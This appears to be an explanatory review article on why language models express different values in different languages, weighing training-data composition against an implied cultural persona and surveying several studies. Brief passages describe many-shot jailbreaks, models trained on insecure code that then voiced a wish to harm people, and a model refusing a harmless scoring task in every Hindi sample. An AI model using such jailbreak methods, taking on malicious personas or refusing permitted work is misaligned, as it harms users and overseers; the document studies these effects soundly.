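# Why language models express different values in different languages: training-data composition or an implied cultural persona

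## What changes when a model is asked the same question in another language?

A language model's expressed values are language-dependent if its value judgments differ when only the language of the exchange changes. For example, a user might ask many times in English and in Russian whether having children is a duty towards society, and the model might tend to agree in one language and disagree in the other. Researchers have looked for such differences in survey answers, advice and ordinary conversations, and have often found them, but they disagree on the cause. The model may reproduce the values in its training text for each language, or it may use the language as evidence about who is speaking and answer as that speaker would.

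Both explanations depend on how developers build these systems. A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous collection of text, the corpus, through the model and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts, and what people tend to write about marriage, work or God. A multilingual corpus contains text in many languages, and the model uses the same set of numbers for all of them. English usually makes up by far the largest share. The kind of text can also differ between languages. For example, one language may appear mainly in news and official documents, and another in forums.

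A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and reward the kinds of answer they prefer. They also use this stage to instil values deliberately. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the values it is aiming for in a document it calls a constitution. An answer in Hindi can therefore reflect Hindi text, text in the corpus's other languages, and post-training, which may work better in some languages than in others.

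### How researchers measure a model's values

One method is to ask the model questions from surveys of people, usually the World Values Survey (WVS), which interviewers give to selected samples of the general population in many countries. Its seventh wave has 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), on topics such as immigration, religious services and whether freedom matters more than security. The survey's organisers localise every question into the native or dominant languages of each region. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gives a typical question, "How important is family in your life?", with four options from "Very important" to "Not at all important". A model can choose from the same options as a human respondent, which makes their answers easy to compare.

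Survey questions give only limited evidence of a model's values, though. A person's answers to different questions are correlated to some extent. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) treats these correlations as something to check for in a model's answers too, since a model could be close to a country's average on every question without resembling anyone who lives there. Survey questions also differ from what users usually ask, as few ever ask a chatbot to rate the importance of family on a four-point scale.

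The alternative is to start from what users actually ask. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) extracted the values in responses from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They defined a value broadly, as a normative consideration that a response states or demonstrates. For example, a response can demonstrate a value by urging the user to check a source or by consoling them. They found 3,307 distinct values, including "transparency". This method captures behaviour that no questionnaire would, but a person or a model has to label the values, and no two conversations are alike.

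### Claude in twenty languages

The largest study of the question so far takes this second approach. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) reported on 309,815 Claude.ai conversations with a subjective element, such as whether to take a new job. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on the site, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

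The researchers first merged the 3,307 values into 339 broader ones by hand. A Claude model then read each conversation and marked every one of the 339 as present or absent, so that a conversation became a row of 339 yes-or-no entries. Comparing languages on 339 separate counts would be hopeless, so the researchers compressed the rows. Values that tend to turn up together ("warm", "encouraging", "positive") went to one end of an axis, and values that tend to be missing when those are present ("rigorous", "accurate") went to the other. Each conversation gets a position on the axis according to which end's values it contains more of. Four axes came out of this:

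- Deference vs. Caution: going along with what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
- Warmth vs. Rigor: positivity and care for the person, or accuracy and precision.
- Depth vs. Brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor vs. Execution: putting uncertainty up front, or delivering a polished and confident result.

People who write in Hindi may ask about different things from people who write in Dutch, so Anthropic controlled statistically for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. The four axes capture 15 percent of the variation that remains after those controls, as The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* explains. By comparison, if the variation were spread evenly over 339 independent values, any four of them would account for a little over 1 percent. The axes still don't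 capture most of the variation between conversations, so two languages with the same position on all four could differ on other values.

Languages differed most on Warmth vs. Rigor and on Candor vs. Execution. Claude leaned furthest towards Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it used polite phrasing and humour and praised the user's ideas and work. It leaned furthest towards Rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Arabic and English fell on opposite sides of every axis, with Claude leaning towards Deference, Warmth, Brevity and Execution in Arabic and towards Caution, Rigor, Depth and Candor in English. Claude showed the most Candor in Dutch and the most Execution in Indonesian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for comments on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and who may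 come away with different ideas of how good it is.

Differences between models give a sense of how large shifts on these axes are. Sonnet 4.6 sat 0.14 standard deviations towards Deference and Opus 4.7 sat 0.24 towards Caution, a gap of 0.38. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be more deferential than a random Opus 4.7 conversation about six times in ten. Users do notice a difference of this size, and Anthropic reports that they had already remarked on how much Opus 4.7 hedges. But the two models still overlap a great deal, and Anthropic calls the differences between models small compared with the variation across conversations.

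The language results have two limitations. First, different people wrote different messages in each of the 20 languages, so Claude was not answering the same question, and the controls can only remove differences that the labels record. Hindi speakers and Russian speakers on Claude.ai might differ in age, profession or how chattily they write, and Anthropic names such signals as possible influences on the values Claude expresses. Second, the labels themselves may be biased by language. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them. Anthropic checked for language bias by having 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but does not rule out that some remains.

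Warmth counts as a value under the broad definition that Huang and colleagues introduced. But evidence that a model's manner changes between languages is not automatically evidence that its moral and political judgments change too. A model that praises a business plan in Hindi and criticizes it in Russian may still take the same position on abortion or women's rights in both languages.

Anthropic writes, "We don't yet know which properties of our training data drive these differences," but its post mentions several possibilities. Some languages have far more training data than others, so training for consistent values may work better in those languages. Professional writing might make up more of the data in one language than in another. Claude may also be following conversational norms that differ between languages, in which case some of the variation could be welcome.

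### The same survey question in eight languages

A controlled test has to keep the question the same across languages. Much earlier work relied on machine translation, which makes differences between answers hard to interpret. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) instead used the European Values Study, a survey whose questionnaires had been translated by people and already used in interviews. The paper matched 142 of the survey's questions across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. It used them to test whether a model is a "polyglot", which gives the same answer in every language, or a "multitude", which behaves like a collection of monolingual models, each with its own values.

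From these they took the 24 questions with a five-point scale, usually running from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree". They asked each question with the five options in all 120 possible orders, with letters or numbers as labels, with three different endings to the prompt (nothing, a space or a new line), and in all eight languages. That makes 5,760 versions of each question. Apart from language, none of these changes should affect the answer of someone who has an opinion. For each version, the researchers recorded the answer label to which the model gave the highest probability.

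The changes often altered the models' answers. The researchers first tested more than thirty openly available models on ten of the 24 questions. Only seven models gave their own most common answer more than 40 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from random picking. All seven had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. On the full set of questions, the most consistent model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer 59 percent of the time, or 77 percent when the researchers merged the five options into agree, neutral and disagree. If such a model is asked a question once in English and once in German, two different answers are therefore very weak evidence that the language made the difference.

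To see which questions a model answers steadily, Labat and colleagues used Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the 5,760 versions that produced answer i. With three merged answers, H is 0 bits if the model always answers alike and 1.585 bits if it spreads its answers evenly. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.11 on taxes for the environment, 0.19 on whether homosexual couples make good parents and 0.26 on whether employers should favour men over women. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 0.06 on the question about men and women.

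These low figures limit how large the effect of language can be. Each language supplies an eighth of the prompts, so if even one consistently produced a different merged answer from the other seven, H would be at least 0.54 bits. Neither model can therefore be a multitude in the full sense on the questions just listed. The paper's example of a multitude is a hypothetical model that agrees in English, but disagrees in German, that work is a duty towards society. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.41 on that item.

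High scores are harder to interpret because they pool every kind of variation in the prompt. The same model scored 1.56 on whether work should come before leisure and 1.46 on whether having children is a duty, but a model that always picked the first option on the list would score 1.52 without any effect of language. When Labat and colleagues compared the languages themselves, they found that the models answered some questions the same way in all eight languages and gave robustly language-specific answers to others, so neither hypothesis fits. They conclude that language-specific behaviour seems to arise in all the consistent models, "but only on certain questions", and suggest that post-training may have fixed the models' answers on some topics but not others.

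That result comes from eight European languages and from open models of the 2024 generation. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a small test posted on an online forum in April 2026, covers stronger models and languages that differ more from one another. Two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) scored sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, with 20 samples per topic and language. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion than in the other languages, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech varied comparatively little. Perhaps unexpectedly, both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores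 in Chinese.

Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between 60 and 70 in every language except Hindi, where it refused to answer in all 20 samples. The two larger models' scores varied more across languages (average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points, against 4.2 for each of the smaller models), but with only four models that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The author tested only four languages and warns against treating the scores as proof that each language has a coherent value system, which seems right.

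Some comparisons find little difference between languages. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) based 15 questions on the World Values Survey, copying some and recasting others as requests for advice, and paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She put each question three times in each language to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. On most questions the answers barely changed. In every language, all three models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's, and they gave a woman whose husband had hit her the same reassurance and referral to support organisations. The clearest exception was DeepSeek, which tried to talk a user out of attending a protest when asked in Chinese but not when asked in English. ChatGPT did not try to dissuade the user.

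Piper's result and the forum test conflict less than they seem to. A standard deviation of six points on a scale of 0 to 100 is small, and a question that allows only "agree" or "disagree" will often fail to detect a shift of that size. The topics also differ, and gender equality, where Piper found such uniformity, was among the stable topics in the forum test too. Piper offers a possible reason for the uniformity. In a chat window, she saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 write out its reasoning in English and then answer in the user's language, but she could not tell whether the other models do the same.

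### Advice with no mention of a culture

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, tested how models answer questions with no cultural content, unlike survey items that mention God, abortion or gender outright. They wrote 20 requests for advice, modelled on a large log of real ChatGPT conversations, such as how to sleep better, how to split retirement savings and how to write a good research paper. They machine-translated these from English into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, and collected ten answers to each question in each language from five small to mid-sized models (Qwen3-14B, two sizes of Cohere's Aya, Mistral's Magistral and the Indian model Sarvam-m).

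They then translated every answer back into English and asked another model to assign it to one of six cultures: English or Western, Chinese, Indian, Latin American, African or Jewish. They told it to consider cues such as individualism versus collectivism, respect for hierarchy, references to family or religion, and tone. The model matched most answers to the culture associated with the original language, so some cultural differences remained after translation.

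It is less clear what survived. An Indian meal plan full of lentils reveals its origin without expressing any value, and an idiom can come through translation intact. Jain and Chopra do not state whether the judge saw the question in English or in the original language, and a question left in Hindi would reveal the answer's origin. At least one question is also less neutral than they intended, because it concerns a house that costs "75lacks", meaning 75 lakh, the South Asian term for 7.5 million. The study provides good evidence that the language of a request changes the cultural setting a model assumes, but less evidence about whether the model's judgments of right and wrong change too.

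Jain and Chopra used a different task to test whether changing the language shifts a model's output only because any disturbance to a prompt does. They gave Qwen3-14B more than 750 questions from CulturalBench, a test of factual knowledge about cultures, in all six languages. Accuracy differed between languages far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). They then appended random strings of characters to the questions. This lowered accuracy somewhat, but the choice of string made no detectable difference (p = 0.80). So random disturbance does not explain why Qwen3-14B's accuracy on these questions differs between languages. They did not run this control on the advice questions or with the other four models.

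### Differences that only look like value shifts

A value shift is a measured change in a model's answers to value questions between two conditions. Several factors can produce a value shift between languages even when the model expresses the same values, and each study controls for only some of them.

| Source of a false shift | Who guards against it, and how |
|---|---|
| Translation error | Labat and colleagues use questionnaires by human translators; Piper paid translators |
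| Answer format | Labat and colleagues try every order of options, two kinds of label and three prompt endings |
| Refusals | *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* reports them apart from the scores; Piper notes them by language |
| Weaker answers in some languages | Jain and Chopra score quality separately from culture |
| Random variation | 20 samples per topic and language in *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, ten answers per question in Jain and Chopra, three in Piper |
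| Different users and topics | Anthropic controls for task, topic and user values |
| A biased judge | Anthropic checks its labeller on translated conversations; Jain and Chopra check their quality scores by swapping languages |

Translation is the most obvious source of error. A language may have both a clinical and an insulting word for homosexuality, and the translator's choice between them can by itself change a model's score. "Agree" in one questionnaire may be a little stronger than its counterpart in another. Human translation reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because even good translators have to choose between near-equivalents.

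The values a model expresses also depend on the form of its answer. Labat and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's most probable answer label sometimes differs from what it writes when it can answer freely. Piper saw more variation on open questions than on agree-or-disagree ones. ChatGPT put good manners first when asked in Chinese which qualities children should learn, but tolerance and respect first when asked in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect when asked in Chinese, which weakens the case for attributing ChatGPT's answer to Chinese culture. Piper concluded that people are too quick to give cultural explanations for random variation.

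Refusals distort averages differently depending on how researchers handle them. Dropping refusals leaves a set of answers that may be unrepresentative, while counting them as neutral shifts the average towards the middle. Refusals also vary between languages with no obvious pattern. Piper found that when models refused a borderline question in one or two of three attempts in English, they generally answered it in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, but also refused it in French and, less often, in Spanish. In the forum test, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 refused only in Hindi. The method of Labat and colleagues avoids refusals by picking the most probable answer label, even where the model would otherwise have declined to answer. This keeps the data complete but records opinions the model might never express when writing freely.

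A model's answers may also change because it is weaker in some languages. Anthropic's documentation, *Multilingual support*, lists results on a general-knowledge test that professional translators translated into 14 languages. Depending on the model, results range from 46.1 to 78.9 percent in Yoruba, 64.7 to 89.5 in Swahili, and 80.1 to 96.7 in Hindi. A model that only half understands a question may fall back on the first or middle option, and its average answer then drifts towards the centre of the scale. This looks like a milder opinion than a "strongly disagree" in English.

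Jain and Chopra found that answers differed in quality as well as in culture. Those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored consistently below those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. They then checked whether the judge was biased against Hindi. English answers translated into Hindi still scored better than Hindi answers translated into English, so the lower scores reflected the answers themselves. For the models in their study, competence is therefore part of what changes with the language. That explanation fits Anthropic's results less well. Several Claude models score 94 percent or more in Hindi on the knowledge test, and poor comprehension seems unlikely to make a model more encouraging.

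## What do the two explanations claim, and where do their predictions differ?

Suppose a model agrees with a statement more often in Arabic than in English, and the difference remains after careful translation, shuffled answer options and all the other checks. The question is the same, so the difference must come from something the model learned in training. On the data-composition account, the model learned that agreement with the statement is more common in Arabic text than in English text. On the persona account, it learned what various kinds of people believe and which of them tend to write in Arabic, and it combines the two to answer.

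Both accounts can predict the same answer to an ordinary question in Arabic. Their predictions differ when the language isn't one the speaker would usually use, for example when a user asks in English for the opinion of a retired teacher from Cairo.

### Answers that reproduce the text of a language

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) gives the clearest version of the data-composition account. It starts from the observation that a model's answers tend to reflect views common among people who use the language of the prompt. The paper hypothesises that this happens because the training data encode different and sometimes conflicting "knowledge" in different languages, so a prompt in Arabic brings out what the model learned from Arabic text.

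In the training-data explanation, both the amount of text and its content matter. Anthropic's suggestion that professional writing may make up more of the data in some languages fits this explanation. If most of a model's Dutch came from contracts and annual reports, its Dutch answers might sound careful and exact without the model having any representation of a Dutch person. The example conversations developers use in post-training also count as training text.

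AlKhamissi and colleagues link text to culture through two assumptions, which they acknowledge are rough. The first is that a language can stand in for its dominant culture, although people in both France and Senegal write French. The second is that a culture writes mostly in one language, although some Egyptians give their opinions online in English. The data-composition account needs neither assumption. It depends on who wrote the Arabic in the corpus, which could be news agencies, translators or a small, well-connected part of the population. The account therefore predicts that a model's Arabic answers will resemble its Arabic training text. Whether they also resemble what Egyptians tell a survey interviewer depends on how well that text represents Egyptians.

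AlKhamissi and colleagues' hypothesis is about where the differences come from, and it leaves open how the model gets from its training text to an answer. It conflicts with the persona account only in a stricter form, in which the model gives an answer in Arabic about as often as similar Arabic passages express it, without representing a speaker.

### Answers given in character

The persona account needs a definition of a persona that applies even when no prompt describes one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona, as long as their values stay consistent.

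A model can predict text better if it infers the writer's persona. For example, if a forum user has defended strict schooling in three posts, a model that uses those posts can better predict a fourth about uniforms. Pretraining therefore rewards this inference, even though no one labels the posts with their writers' beliefs.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this idea into mathematical form. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the hidden state of the speaker, including beliefs, emotions and goals. The distribution of human utterances is then

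p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The equation can be read as two steps, picking a speaker who fits the conversation and then producing what that speaker would write next. A few lines of conversation fit many speakers, so the possible continuations vary widely. Pretraining pushes the model's predictions towards the distribution of text in the corpus. If people wrote the corpus and it is representative, the model should end up close to this mixture of speakers.

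The equation does not show that a model contains anything corresponding to z, because any model that matched the corpus perfectly would satisfy it, however it arrived at its predictions. The persona account depends on a separate claim, which Kang and colleagues take from earlier work, that a model develops internal representations of a speaker's state as a by-product of learning to predict text.

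So far this concerns models fresh from pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to assistants such as Claude. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character whose lines the author writes. They claim no originality for this and credit several earlier writers, but they give it a name and a more exact statement:

1. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
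2. Each example in post-training serves as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given that response gain weight, and the others lose it.
3. A distribution over Assistant personas remains at the end, and the text of each conversation narrows it further.
4. To predict what an AI assistant will do, one should ask what the Assistant, as the model understands that character, would do.

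One of their examples shows how a superficial cue can change unrelated answers. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as though it were the 19th century, for instance giving the number of US states as 38. According to the theory, this happens because a person who uses such names is probably from the 19th century, and such a person would also count 38 states. An Arabic sentence might similarly make some speakers more likely than others, and those speakers also have views on marriage and religion.

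Applying the theory to languages also requires assuming that the model treats the language of a conversation as evidence about the character's values, and not only as a sign of which language to reply in. If a developer trained an assistant on thousands of conversations in which the same character expressed the same opinions in twenty languages, the language of a new conversation would not be evidence of the character's values. The persona selection model could still be correct about that assistant, but the persona account of language-dependent values would be wrong.

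Researchers disagree about how much the persona can still vary after post-training. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of the conversation, so that only things like the speaker's current goals still vary. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues explicitly deny that the Assistant is a single persona that stays the same in every context. They use this variation to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. These examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

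If Kang and colleagues are right, and language acts only through the persona, language should greatly change the values expressed by models that have only been pretrained, and barely change those expressed by assistants. Labat and colleagues found that post-trained models gave language-specific answers to some questions. If language works through personas at all, post-training had not completely fixed the persona in place in those models.

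*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests how quickly the inferred speaker might change. When a model reads text in a character's voice without having received the prompt for that character, it predicts the opening words very poorly, but its predictions improve over the next several dozen tokens. The paper tentatively interprets this as the model moving from the Assistant to the character as evidence accumulates. A survey question in Arabic is often several dozen tokens long. But the model's predictions would also improve if it were merely adapting to a style.

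### Whose persona changes?

On the persona account as defined here, a question in Arabic changes which character answers. On a closely related account, the character stays the same, but the model guesses that the user is Arab and adapts its answer to suit. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, hypothesise something similar, which they call implicit cultural personalisation.

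Inferring a user's cultural background and adapting the answer to it are separate steps, and a model might do the first without the second, as the title of *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) suggests. The distinction matters most for questions such as "Do you agree that work is a duty towards society?" An assistant could recognise that its user is Egyptian and still give the same opinion it gives everyone else. The paper tests six versions of each conversation, ranging from no sign of the user's background, through hints, to an outright statement.

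Experiments do not always distinguish the two. Resck and colleagues define their problem in terms of a fixed user, but they fix that user with the prompt "You are a person from Mexico," which assigns the nationality to the model rather than the user.

### The comparison with bilingual people

People who have absorbed two cultures sometimes interpret the same situation differently depending on the language they are using or other reminders of one culture. Psychologists call this cultural frame switching. Maricopa's *Cultural Switching*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which Chinese Americans who had seen American icons such as Superman more often attributed behaviour to causes inside the person. In *Multicultural Minds*, Hong, Morris and colleagues (2000) proposed that such people hold more than one body of cultural knowledge, and that the one they use to interpret a situation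 depends on how readily each comes to mind.

The comparison makes language-dependent values in a model seem less strange, but it does not prove that a model has personas or that its answers change for the same reason a person's do. People learn about a culture by living among other people, while a model learns about it from text, and two different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of answers.

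The comparison does not clearly favour the persona account either. In Hong and colleagues' explanation, a cue makes certain knowledge accessible while the person stays the same. This is at least as similar to AlKhamissi and colleagues' idea of a prompt that brings out language-specific knowledge as it is to an actor taking a different part. On the other hand, Superman as a cue changed people's answers without any change of language, which fits the view that language is one cue among many.

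According to *How cultures move through minds*, a cultural frame operates only to the extent that it is both accessible and applicable to the situation. If the same condition applies to frame switching in models, a change of language might shift a model's answers about duties to parents but not its answers about car taxes, which would be consistent with either explanation.

### Where the language enters the calculation

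The mixture of speakers provides a notation in which to state both accounts. Let z now stand for a kind of speaker. Then

p(answer | question, language) = Σ_z p(z | question, language) × p(answer | question, language, z).

The speaker term, p(z | question, language), is the probability of each kind of speaker given the question and its language. The answer term, p(answer | question, language, z), is how often that kind of speaker gives the answer when writing in that language. Multiplying the two terms for each kind of speaker and adding up the results gives the overall probability of the answer. This is a basic rule of probability, so it holds whatever happens inside the model.

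The two accounts differ in how the language affects the answer. On a pure persona account, the language changes only the speaker term. Once the speaker is known, the language makes no further difference, so p(answer | question, language, z) = p(answer | question, z). On the data-composition account, either the language changes the answer term, or the model goes directly from question and language to answer and the sum over speakers is unnecessary.

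A small example with made-up numbers shows the difference. Suppose that there are only two kinds of speaker. Traditionalists agree with a statement with probability 0.8 and modernists with probability 0.3. Given an English question, the model puts the probability of a traditionalist at 0.1. Given the same question in Arabic, it puts it at 0.7. The probability of agreement is then

English: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35

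Arabic: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65.

Each kind of speaker holds the same views in both languages, so the whole gap of 0.30 comes from a change in how likely each kind of speaker is.

The data-composition account also predicts these two numbers if 35 percent of the relevant English passages in the corpus agree with the statement and 65 percent of the Arabic ones do. Repeating the plain question in both languages therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations.

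Suppose an experimenter makes the speaker a traditionalist in both English and Arabic. The pure persona account predicts agreement of 0.8 in each language. The data-composition account predicts that a gap will remain, because a model answering in Arabic still relies on its Arabic training text, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap.

The language may also act through both terms at once. Suppose the English figures stay the same, but in Arabic the probability of a traditionalist rises only to 0.4 and both kinds of speaker agree more often, with probabilities of 0.95 for traditionalists and 0.45 for the others. Agreement in Arabic is again 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.65. But with the speaker fixed as a traditionalist, the model agrees with probability 0.80 in English and 0.95 in Arabic. This gap of 0.15 is half the original one, so in this example half of the original gap came through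 the speaker term and half through the answer term. Real results will rarely divide so neatly, since one kind of speaker may shift more than another, but the share of the gap that remains when the speaker is fixed is still far more informative than whether any gap remains.

This is partly because a description in a prompt never fully specifies the speaker. Kang and colleagues stress that a few demographic traits fit a very wide range of people. A "retired teacher from Cairo" who writes in English may have studied abroad, while one who writes in Arabic is probably closer to the average retired teacher. If the description raises the probability of a traditionalist to 0.90 in English and 0.98 in Arabic, agreement is 0.75 in English and 0.79 in Arabic. A small gap remains even though the language acts only through the speaker term.

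Defenders of the persona account should also avoid counting "traditionalist writing in Arabic" and "traditionalist writing in English" as different kinds of speaker, because the account could then fit any pair of numbers. Minder and colleagues' definition makes this tempting. It requires a persona to have consistent values, so a model whose values change with the language has switched persona by definition. To be testable, the account needs evidence beyond the disputed answers that the speaker changed. For example, a description of the supposed speaker might reproduce the same answers, or several unrelated traits might change together.

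### Two routes from the same text

Personas come from training data too. A model learns from its corpus which kinds of speaker exist, what each believes and how often each writes in Arabic. Minder and colleagues use this to create a character with chosen values. They insert short first-person reflections into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, then use post-training to attach the assistant to that character. So if adding Arabic text to a corpus makes a model's Arabic answers more typical of Arabic speakers, the result fits both explanations.

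The two explanations differ on how a model gets from its training text to an answer. Suppose the Arabic text in a corpus never discusses whether robots should look after elderly parents. Under the training-data explanation, the model has no Arabic opinions on the question to reproduce, so it must draw on text in other languages or on Arabic text about something similar. Under the persona explanation, it can use what it has learned about people who write in Arabic, such as their views on family duty, to infer what they would probably think of the robots.

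The route also matters to a developer who wants a model to express the same values in every language. If answers come directly from the text of each language, the developer has to change that text or outweigh it with further training in each language. If they come through an implied speaker, it may be enough to teach the model that its Assistant is the same character in every language.

### Five tests

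Explanations based on character can be too easy to construct after the fact. One reader made this objection to some of the main evidence in *The persona selection model*, in the comments on it. Researchers had trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that writing such code suggests a malicious character. The reader replied that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who know too little about security, so the theory could have explained a harmless model just as well.

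One author answered that the training examples contained vulnerabilities inserted for no apparent reason, and that it would have been absurd to count a harmless result in the theory's favour. That seems a fair defence of this example. But the reader also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, and both accounts of language-dependent values should have to provide them. The table lists what each account predicts for five tests, using English and Arabic as the example for the first three.

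| Test | Persona account predicts | Data-composition account predicts | Counts against the persona account | Counts against the data-composition account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the persona and change the language | The same answers in both languages, and answers that suit the persona | A gap between the languages remains | A large gap remains, although the answers clearly respond to the persona | The gap disappears, even on questions that the description does not settle |
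| Name the persona in English | Answers in English "as an Arabic speaker" shift on the same questions as ordinary Arabic answers | Those answers follow English text about Arabic speakers | The two prompts shift different questions, or the same ones in opposite directions | The shifts match even where English text about Arabic speakers differs from Arabic text |
| Train copies of a model on the same content, one in each language | The copies' values may diverge, because the language of the training text is evidence about the speaker | Both copies shift in the same way | The copies shift alike, although the model still associates the languages with different speakers | The copies diverge towards the values associated with each language |
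| Train on different cultural content in one language | Values shift, even on topics that the new text never mentions | Values shift on the topics that the text covers | The shift stops at the topics covered | The shift extends to unrelated topics, or there is none |
| Use a language with little text of its own but much text about its speakers | Answers move towards the values that text in other languages attributes to those speakers | Answers follow the little text there is, or resemble those in the main training language | Answers stay close to the English ones, although the model can describe the speakers' values | Answers match outsiders' descriptions that the language's own text does not support |

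Resck and colleagues formally define a test that fixes the persona and varies the language. Let M(u, x, l) be the model's response to question x in language l for a person u. The model is inconsistent if M(u, x, l₁) and M(u, x, l₂) differ in meaning for some pair of languages. In their example, the same British user gets Shakespeare as an answer in English and Cervantes in Spanish. They also point out that a model can be consistent and still ignore the persona, for example by giving a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language. In the example with traditionalists, agreement of 0.5 in both languages would also be consistent, but the persona account predicts 0.8.

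A gap that survives this test may arise because the model understands one of the languages less well, so it does not automatically support the data-composition account. Marks and colleagues allow for this when they discuss odd mistakes by AI assistants, which they say may come from a model portraying the right character badly. A gap caused by the content of Arabic text should move answers towards the values in that text, which poor comprehension would do only by chance.

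Two study designs help locate the effect of language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares English prompts that state the user's country with prompts that state the same country in the user's own language. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) uses American and Saudi personas and varies the language of the persona's description separately from the language of the survey question. If only the language of the description mattered, that would suggest that the effect comes from the words used to introduce the speaker rather than the language of the question.

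The opposite test keeps the language English and changes the speaker by naming a persona. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) makes this type of comparison for advice about personal relationships, with 600 questions and 12 languages. However, an explicit persona gives the model different evidence than a sentence written in Arabic does. People who write in Arabic rarely announce that they are Arabic speakers, and a model may take the announcement as a request to exaggerate.

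In the worked example, a plain Arabic question leaves the model with a mixture of possible speakers to imitate, and agreement is 0.65. If the model interprets "answer as an Arabic speaker" as a request to imitate a traditionalist, agreement would rise to 0.8. A larger shift in the same direction under the explicit instruction is therefore only weak evidence against the persona account. It would be much stronger evidence if the instruction changed answers on entirely different questions from those affected by asking in Arabic.

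**The same content in two languages.** The persona account predicts a gap in values here. Just as replies with archaic bird names can suggest a 19th-century speaker, replies in Arabic can suggest an Arab one, even when they are exact translations from English. The test only works on a model that already associates the two languages with different people. If a model were trained from scratch on nothing but perfect translations, its data would contain the same speakers with the same opinions in both languages, and neither account would predict a gap.

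If the content changes but the language stays the same, both accounts predict that the model's values will change, so it is more informative to measure how far the change spreads to other topics. Even a wide spread would not rule out the data-composition account, because opinions about dress and marriage occur together in text, and a model could learn that connection without representing the people who hold them.

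Inoculation prompting, a technique that Marks and colleagues discuss, suggests a sharper version. Researchers train a model on the same insecure code as before but change the user's message so that it asks for insecure code. The model then does not become broadly malicious, since writing bad code on request is not a sign of bad character. An experimenter could likewise train one copy of a model to express certain opinions as its own, and another to produce the same opinions when a user asks it to imitate someone else. The cultural content of the two training sets would be nearly identical. A broad change in the first copy alone would favour the persona account, while similar changes in both would favour the data-composition account.

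A language may have little text of its own even though much has been written about its speakers. Tibetan might be an example, since outsiders have written a great deal about Tibetan beliefs. Some evidence suggests that descriptions alone can shape a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the researchers had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so.

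In the Pangolin experiment, however, the researchers named the character in the prompt. A question in Tibetan contains no such name, so the model would have to understand the question, recognise the language, connect it with what it has read about Tibetans in English or Chinese, and apply that to its own answer. A model that fails at any of these steps may answer much as it does in English, so experimenters need to check each step separately before they count that result against the persona account.

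## Do the shifts move towards what speakers of the language believe?

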